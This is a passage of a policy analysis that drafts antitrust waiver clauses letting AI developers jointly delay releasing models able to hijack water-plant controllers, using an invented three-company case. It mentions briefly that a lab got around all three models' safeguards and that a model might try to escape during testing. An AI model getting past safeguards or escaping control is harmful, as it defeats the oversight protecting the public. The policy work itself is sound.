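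Suppression of safety technology is harder to prove because the evidence is a product that nobody has seen. A waiver can guarantee that every participant remains free to adopt and advertise a better safeguard. But no wording can make companies compete on safety if they have all quietly decided that safety costs too much.

Statutory drafting can do less to prevent political favoritism than other abuses. Congress can require officials to decide by a deadline and publish their reasons, which would make unequal treatment easier to see. It could require both agencies to agree, but that is a weaker check now that both answer to the same president. It could also protect any agreement that meets fixed conditions, with no official deciding, much as S. 5105 calls for notice but not approval. That would prevent an administration from refusing clearance to its critics, but it would also prevent officials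 from stopping a cartel before it started.

Dishonest officials can use any extra power meant for catching collusion to favor their friends. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who do not answer to the president, can sue today, but a full exemption would take away their power to act against collusion or favoritism.

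## What a waiver would need to say

The wording of an exemption determines how much power plaintiffs and state officials lose. A hypothetical case makes the drafting choices easier to compare.

In January 2027 three developers, Arden, Brill and Corso, each test an unreleased model and find that it can, without human help, take over the controllers that run water treatment plants. An outside laboratory that works for all three tells them, with their permission, that they have the same problem. The main manufacturers need until the end of April to repair the controllers. None of the developers wants to delay its release alone, so on 1 February they ask to withhold this class of models from customers for 60 days, from 1 March to 29 April.

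The indented clauses below are sample wording for a statute. "The official" means the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Companies can put most of the same terms into a request for an agency letter or a supervised agreement, but only Congress can give legal force to the clauses on lawsuits and state law.

### Who may take part

Naming the participants in a waiver lets officials and customers know exactly who has agreed to what, but leaves newcomers unprotected. A waiver could instead cover a class such as "frontier developers", so that newcomers qualify automatically, but then nobody can be sure who belongs to the class. The simplest compromise is to name the founding participants and let others join on the same terms.

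Suppose a startup called Dunmore expects to have a similar model in April. It may miss the warnings and the repair work if it can't join, but if it has to join, three larger competitors will be deciding when it may sell its product. The waiver should therefore give Dunmore the right to join without requiring it to.

Outside experts need a separate status. The draft pandemic agreement that AdvaMed, a medical technology trade group, commented on distinguished members from "attendees", experts the chair invited to give technical advice. Water engineers could likewise attend the developers' meetings without becoming parties to the delay.

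Suppliers are harder to deal with because a promise from a chip maker or cloud company could cut off a developer outside the agreement. Google and some other developers also rent computers to their competitors, so a drafter can't simply exclude all suppliers. Instead, the clause has to limit what companies do as suppliers.

> The participants are the developers named in the request. Any other developer may join on the same terms by notifying the official, and no developer has to join. A participant may not use the agreement as a reason to restrict the supply of chips, computing power or data to anyone.

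### The risk and the permitted conduct

A broad list of risks, like the one in S. 5105, lets developers respond to a danger that Congress did not foresee, but it also lets them connect almost any release to an item on it. A narrow description is harder to abuse but could be out of date within months. Congress can use both by putting a general list in the statute and requiring each waiver request to identify one capability found in testing. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) was similarly tied to one emergency.

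The request must identify one dangerous ability that each participant's model has shown in an independent test and the harm that ability could cause.

A waiver can give developers a general permission to "coordinate" or a closed list of permitted conduct. A closed list makes it easier to see when cooperation is turning into collusion, as it did when the German carmakers moved from useful technical work to a cartel over the same equipment. Developers would prefer the general permission, because they can't predict what a new danger will require. The list should cover near misses as well as actual incidents, as Felstead suggests, because a developer can learn as much from an attack that almost succeeded as from one that did.

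> The participants may exchange test methods, incident reports and other evidence about the identified ability, jointly develop safeguards against it, and carry out a delay that the official has approved. This section protects no other conduct.

### Forbidden topics

Alden Abbott, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists wage agreements among the things a safe harbour should not cover. The equivalent list in the U.S. Senate bill bans exchanges of price and cost information but omits pay. A drafter should add pay to the list, because AI developers offer very large salaries to compete for a small number of researchers, and companies that lend each other engineers for safety work have an obvious reason to agree not to hire them away.

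Developers can also divide a market without discussing prices. In an example from Felstead, one developer concentrates on business customers and another on consumers, with an understanding that each will stay out of the other's sector. Safety talks could unintentionally lead to such a division if each company offered to specialize in the uses it knew how to make safe.

A complete ban on discussing product plans would not work for Arden, Brill and Corso, because they can't arrange a delay without revealing that they have something to delay. But they don't need to know each other's launch dates, because an independent body can collect the dates and tell the official how long the arrangement would actually delay each model.

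> The participants may not discuss or agree on prices, costs, customers, pay, hiring or the division of any market. They may not discuss product plans, except to state that a model has the identified ability. Each participant must give its planned release dates only to the independent body.

### The purpose test

The Law Reform Institute's draft of May 2025, which Felstead quotes, would have protected sharing "for the purpose of" preventing, investigating or mitigating a risk from a frontier model. Almost any company could meet that test by pointing to some safety purpose. S. 5105 requires an exclusive purpose, with a small allowance for others. That is much stricter, but it encourages plaintiffs to search for evidence of another motive, such as an email in which a sales manager welcomes the delay.

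Both tests depend on what people were thinking. A court could more easily check whether the restriction went further than the danger required. In the invented case, it could compare the 60 days with the manufacturers' repair schedule. Developers would fairly object that a judge ruling years later, knowing no attack took place, might decide 40 days would have been enough. The clause should therefore limit the court to considering what the companies could have known at the time.

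The sample keeps a mild purpose test in addition to the necessity test. A necessity test alone would protect a company that supported a justified delay only because its own model was late. That may be acceptable, since the company's motives don't make customers worse off, but a company with such motives is also likely to exaggerate the evidence.

> A participant must act mainly to reduce the identified risk. A restriction may not be broader, or last longer, than the evidence reasonably available at the time supported.

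### Notice, approval and the waiting period

Congress can let companies act without telling anyone, require notice, require notice and a waiting period, or require approval. For warnings about a flaw, speed matters most and the harm to competition is small, so developers should be able to share them without giving notice. An agreement to delay a release deserves closer scrutiny because customers start losing something on the first day.

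A notice that takes effect at once, as in S. 5105, works well if a model is about to reach the public, but it also lets a cartel start before anyone has read its notice. With prior approval, an official checks the plan first, but a short-staffed office could take too long to prevent the harm. A deadline for the decision deals with part of this problem, and letting urgent plans start for a short period before approval deals with much of the rest.

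The drafter must also decide what happens if the official misses the deadline. Australia treats the regulator's silence as permission, so officials can't block an application by ignoring it. But companies could then win permission by submitting more material than an overworked office can review in time. For a restriction on output, it is safer to treat a missed deadline as a refusal and let the applicants ask a court to order a decision.

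The official also needs technical advice to judge the evidence. Publishing that advice along with the decision would make political favoritism easier to notice.

> Participants may exchange information under this section without notice. They may not begin a delay without the official's written approval. The official must obtain advice from a federal technical body, decide within 21 days of receiving a complete request, and publish the advice and the reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the official misses the deadline for a decision, the request counts as refused, and the applicant may ask a court to order a decision. If the technical body certifies an immediate danger, the participants may begin at once, but must stop after 21 days or on refusal, whichever comes first.

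For a complete request of 1 February, the deadline would be 22 February, a week before the delay begins.

### Meetings, data and reports

An antitrust lawyer at every meeting can stop a conversation as soon as it turns to prices. Companies can arrange this without government help, but the lawyer works for them. A federal official is more independent but harder to find. It makes sense to have a lawyer at routine technical meetings and an official whenever the participants discuss a delay.

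Someone also has to hold information that the official needs but competitors shouldn't see, such as test scores, launch dates and lists of customers with early access. The independent body can tell participants, for example, whether a model is in the restricted class without sharing the detailed scores, which Brill could use to work out how far ahead Arden was.

> An antitrust lawyer must attend every meeting under this section, and a federal official must attend any meeting about a delay. Either may end the meeting if someone raises a forbidden topic. The participants must keep minutes for seven years and show them to the Justice Department or the FTC on request. The independent body may not give one participant's confidential information to another.

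Customers have a good reason to want immediate public notice, because they may be planning around a model that won't arrive. Security officials may want silence, because attackers would learn where to look from an announcement about water plants. A short notice at the start can list the participants and dates without identifying the flaw, and a fuller account can follow once the plants are safe.

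On the day a delay begins, the official must publish the participants' names, a general description of the restricted models and the end date. The participants must report to both agencies every 30 days. Within 90 days after the delay ends, the official must publish what it achieved and what customers lost because of it.

### Lawsuits and state law

The legal effect of the waiver matters most to the developers' lawyers. Suppose Arden, Brill and Corso together have 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The subscribers would pay $400 million over two months, and a court might value the missing improvements at 5% of that, or $20 million. Treble damages would be $60 million.

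Congress could limit damages to the $20 million, as the Research Act does for joint research. Each subscriber would get $2, and the developers could easily afford the loss. Supporters would argue that companies that really expect to prevent a disaster should be willing to pay for the wait. But developers would agree to fewer delays than the public would want, because they would pay the whole bill while most of the benefit would go to people who drink the water. The parties would also litigate for years over what an unreleased improvement was worth.

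A complete defence against damages removes both problems, but it leaves subscribers without compensation and weakens the threat of private suits. Congress can keep some of that threat by preserving injunctions, which can stop a harmful agreement without exposing the members of a beneficial one to damages. Felstead reports that the Law Reform Institute's draft would have let the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions against conduct it otherwise exempted. Extending that right to states and to developers harmed by the agreement would allow challenges from parties who do not answer to the president.

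A waiver would need to say explicitly how it affects state law. S. 5105 relies on a definition of consistent state laws that judges could read in two ways, and companies planning a 60-day delay can't wait for an appeals court to decide which reading is correct.

> No person or state may recover damages or penalties under federal or state antitrust law for conduct that this section protects. The Justice Department, the FTC, a state attorney general or a developer harmed by the agreement may ask a federal court to end a delay that violates the approved terms or is no longer necessary.

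### Burden of proof

S. 5105 requires the company to prove that it had a proper purpose, while section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires the plaintiff to prove that the company's purpose was unlawful.

The section 708 rule suits a delay that an official has examined. Arden can prove from its records that it followed the approved terms, while a plaintiff who alleges a hidden motive should produce evidence of one. For exchanges that no official has reviewed, the company should also have to prove its purpose. Each participant should answer only for its own conduct. If Corso secretly uses the talks to compare salaries, Arden and Brill shouldn't lose their protection unless they joined in.

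> A participant must prove that it followed this section and any approved terms. If the official approved the conduct, a plaintiff may defeat the defence by proving that the participant misled the official or acted in order to restrict competition. If the official did not approve the conduct, the participant must also prove its purpose. One participant's breach does not remove another's protection.

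### Withdrawal and expiry

Officials need to be able to withdraw a mistaken approval, but few companies would rely on an approval if its withdrawal could expose them to damages for what they had already done. The FTC already protects good-faith reliance on its advisory opinions, and a statute can extend the same protection to private lawsuits.

> The official may withdraw an approval on five days' written notice. A participant keeps its protection for conduct before the withdrawal took effect, unless it withheld or misstated a material fact.

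A sunset clause makes Congress review the evidence again. It can also leave companies without legal protection if Congress is busy with other matters and doesn't renew the waiver in time, as happened when the 2015 cybersecurity statute lapsed more than once. Letting companies finish an approved delay after the waiver expires reduces the damage from a lapse.

The pace of AI progress is another reason to keep a waiver short. Felstead reports that, according to the evaluation group METR, the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, it would double six times in two years, and the systems could handle tasks 64 times as long. The definitions Congress wrote for older models might then no longer describe the dangerous ones.

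> This section expires two years after enactment. It continues to protect conduct that occurred before it expired, and participants may complete a delay that the official approved before then.

### Extra terms for a coordinated delay

Anthropic's research institute, quoted by Felstead, wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A waiver that left those points to later talks would let competitors negotiate, after the official's review had ended, how much to restrict their output.

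#### Trigger

The trigger can be a fixed test result or an expert's judgment. Experts can recognize a danger that the test misses, but companies can pressure them. A test is easier to check, although a developer can try to influence the result. Expert judgment is best used to end a delay early, because a mistake there does not extend the restriction.

Suppose the agreement restricts any model that takes over a simulated water plant in at least 5 of 100 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 8% would score below 5 by luck in about 9% of tests. If its developer could run the test five times and submit only the lowest score, the model would have about a 38% chance of escaping the restriction. The agreement therefore has to fix the number of tests and require the developer to report every result.

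> A delay may cover only models that reach the approved score in the approved test. The independent body must run the test and count every result. A developer may have a model retested only after changing the model or its safeguards.

#### Scope

Restricting ordinary customers' access is the narrowest measure that would protect the water plants. Arden, Brill and Corso can keep training their models, because the immediate danger is that an attacker will rent one. A restriction on internal use would make more sense if a model had tried to escape during a test.

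The manufacturers and water utilities should have access during the delay so they can find and repair the flaws. The waiver needs to protect this exception expressly. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos model for defensive work, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute cites a warning that this coalition might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The official should approve the access rules so that the developers can't use early access to reward favored customers.

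> A delay may restrict only the stages of development or use that create the identified risk. Participants must give any qualified organization access for defensive work, on terms the official approves. They may not delay a safeguard, or restrict how any participant develops or advertises one.

#### Maximum length

A fixed limit on the delay, with one extension based on new evidence, allows for a repair that runs a little late without letting the participants renew the delay indefinitely. With no limit, developers could keep waiting for certainty that may never come.

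The length of a pause also affects competition from developers outside the agreement. At METR's rate, a developer that carried on for 60 days would increase the length of tasks its systems could complete by about 40%, and one that carried on for a year would increase it eightfold. The participants would keep training their models, so they might lose little of this progress, but they would lose customers.

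> A delay may last no more than 60 days. The official may extend it once, by up to 30 days, on new evidence. The participants may not begin another delay for the same ability within a year.

#### Verification

Each participant will want proof that the others are waiting. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could provide it, and the six companies that backed the White House accord have already accepted some kind of inspection in principle.

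Inspectors also need someone to act on what they find. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. If the competitors punished a cheat themselves, the arrangement would look even more like a cartel. The official should impose the penalty, and the other participants should be free to stop waiting.

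The laboratory that found the shared problem works for the three developers, so the official should appoint a different body to check the delay and fund that body from a fee.

> The official must appoint the independent body and pay it from a fee charged to the participants. That body must check compliance every week and report any breach to the official within one day. A participant that knowingly violates the delay loses its protection from the date of the breach, and the others may withdraw from the delay immediately. The participants may not punish one another.

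#### Who lifts the delay

The participants are badly placed to decide when the delay should end, because whoever is furthest behind has a reason to prolong it and whoever is furthest ahead has a reason to stop. An automatic end date avoids this argument, and the independent body can end the delay sooner if the manufacturers finish early.

A right to leave is more controversial. It weakens the promise, because each developer knows that another might return to the market. But without it, Arden could be bound by an agreement it no longer thought necessary. Requiring a week's notice lets any developer leave while giving the others time to prepare.

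> A delay ends on its approved end date, or earlier if the official orders it to end or the independent body finds that the risk no longer justifies it. A participant may leave on seven days' notice to the official, who must inform the other participants.

#### Developers outside the agreement

Felstead cites a warning from Anthropic's institute that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Participants may therefore want to stop outsiders from releasing similar models, but a private agreement should not let them do so. They can warn Dunmore about the flaw and offer it the tests. If Dunmore releases a comparable model anyway, the others may achieve little by delaying further.

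> The participants may not penalize a developer for staying outside the agreement or ask anyone else to penalize it. They must offer that developer the safety information it needs to address the identified risk. If a comparable model becomes widely available, the independent body must decide within three days whether the delay still reduces the risk.

### The request

With those terms, Arden, Brill and Corso could write a short request. This version names the controllers only in a confidential annex, on the assumption that the department will publish the request.

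> On 1 February 2027, Arden, Brill and Corso ask for approval to withhold one class of AI models from customers from 1 March to 29 April 2027. Until you answer, each of us will decide alone whether to release its own model. The class consists of models that take over a simulated water treatment plant, without human help, in at least 5 of 100 attempts. Each of us has one such model. The testing laboratory is sending you the scores, which we have not shown each other. An attacker could rent such a model and shut off or contaminate a city's water. The manufacturers of the plant's controllers have details of the flaws and expect to finish repairs by 29 April, according to the attached schedule. We considered milder measures, but the laboratory got around the safeguards on all three models within two days, and a 30-day delay would end before the repairs were ready. None of us is willing to wait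 alone while the others sell comparable models. We will continue to sell our existing models and to set our prices separately. We may train and test the restricted models, and we will give manufacturers and water utilities access to them for repairs. We will restrict no other model and no other developer, and any developer may join on the same terms. We ask you to appoint an independent body to check compliance every week, and we will pay its costs through your office. The delay will end early if that body finds that the risk no longer justifies it. If the repairs are late, we will send evidence by 15 April and ask for no more than 30 extra days. We attach the agreement, the minutes of every discussion we have had on this subject, and the confidential annex.

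An honest request for a waiver to coordinate a delay has to admit that no company will wait alone, because that is why the companies need the waiver. If the waiver's protection fails, a plaintiff can quote that admission as proof of an agreement to restrict output.

### The request under three instruments

The three instruments differ in speed as well as in oversight and protection.

#### A business review letter

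Even on its fast track, the Justice Department aims to answer within 60 to 90 days, which means between 2 April and 2 May. An answer on 2 April would leave 28 days of the planned delay, and an answer on 2 May would come after the delay had ended.

The department would probably not clear the delay anyway, for the reasons that applied to the six-month delay in the earlier example. The narrow class of models and the repair schedule make this request easier to defend, but three competitors would still be withholding products. The developers also couldn't safely start the delay while waiting for the department's answer, because a plaintiff could cite an early start as evidence of intent, as in *Buist*.

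Even after a favorable letter, the 10 million subscribers could still claim their $60 million.

#### A supervised agreement

The purpose of the delay fits Section 708 fairly well, because protecting water plants is part of protecting critical infrastructure. The request also includes reasons why filters and a shorter delay would fail, which helps the Attorney General find that nothing less restrictive would work.

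The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* announced the finding for the pandemic agreement, but its summary mostly repeats the statutory test. A finding on Arden's request should explain why each alternative in the request was inadequate, so that a court could see what the government had approved.

The procedure is the main obstacle. If the President acted on 1 February and the official spent the required ten days consulting the Attorney General and the FTC, the official could publish the rules on 11 February, and they could take effect on 13 March at the earliest. The companies would then still need a meeting, a certificate and the Attorney General's finding. At the speed of the 2020 agreement, the delay would begin in late June. The emergency shortcut would not help because no water plant has been damaged yet.

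Officials could save time by adopting the rules and a general agreement in advance. The three developers would then need only a detailed plan under that agreement, called a "plan of action". But the plan would also need its own certificate and finding under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*.

#### The Senate bill

If S. 5105 were law, the three developers could send their notice on 1 February and start the same day. The request describes a specific risk and a limited restriction, so it would easily satisfy the notice requirement. In a lawsuit, the repair schedule would be the developers' best evidence that safety was their exclusive purpose.

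Giving water utilities access would help the developers resist an injunction, because the Attorney General could not easily argue that the delay was making the plants less safe.

The bill's weakness is that the companies could send a worse notice and still begin at once. The notice could describe the restricted class as "models with advanced hacking abilities" and leave out the end date, the independent body and the right to join. The companies might lose in court later, but by then customers could have waited a year. Congress could fix this by adding the approval clause and the delay terms above.

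| Question | Business review letter | Section 708 agreement | S. 5105, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the delay begin on 1 March? | Only if the department answered unusually fast | No, unless officials had prepared the rules and a general agreement in advance | Yes |
| Who examines the need for it first? | The Justice Department | The President's delegate and the Attorney General | Nobody |
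| What protects the developers from federal prosecution? | The department's stated intention, which it can change | A defence | A defence |
| What could subscribers recover if they proved a $20 million loss? | $60 million | Nothing, if the defence succeeds | Nothing, if the defence succeeds |
| Could a state recover under its own antitrust law? | Yes | Not under a similar law, if the defence succeeds | Probably not, but judges could disagree |
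| Who has to prove the companies' purpose in a private suit? | The letter changes nothing | The plaintiff, to defeat the defence | The developers |
| What would customers learn? | The request and the answer | That an agreement exists, and the Attorney General's finding | Nothing from the notice |
| Would it protect them abroad? | No | No | No |

For this case, the supervised agreement best combines scrutiny and protection, but only if officials prepare it before the danger appears. Only the bill would reliably work by 1 March. A letter would be more useful for the developers' earlier exchange of test results, which needs less protection.

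### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer should refuse a request that has any of the defects below, unless the companies remove the defect. For less serious problems, such as a missing document or an unclear date, the reviewer can send the request back.

| What to check | Refuse if |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Nobody outside the companies has tested for the danger |
| Need | A shorter delay, a safeguard or separate decisions would reduce the risk about as well |
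| Scope | The restriction covers models that have not reached the test score, or stages of work that do not create the risk |
| Length | There is no end date, or the participants can extend the delay themselves |
| Membership | A developer with a similar model cannot join, or has to |
| Outsiders | The participants may cut off supplies, customers or safety information |
| Topics | The plan involves prices, customers, pay, hiring or unrelated product plans |
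| Safeguards | Any participant has to wait before adopting or advertising a better one |
| Verification | The participants choose the inspectors, pay them directly or can dismiss them |
| Records | Officials cannot attend the meetings about the delay or read the minutes |
| Disclosure | The companies have left out earlier talks, side agreements or unfavorable test results |
| Legal effect | The protection extends to conduct outside the approved terms, or prevents a court from ending the delay |
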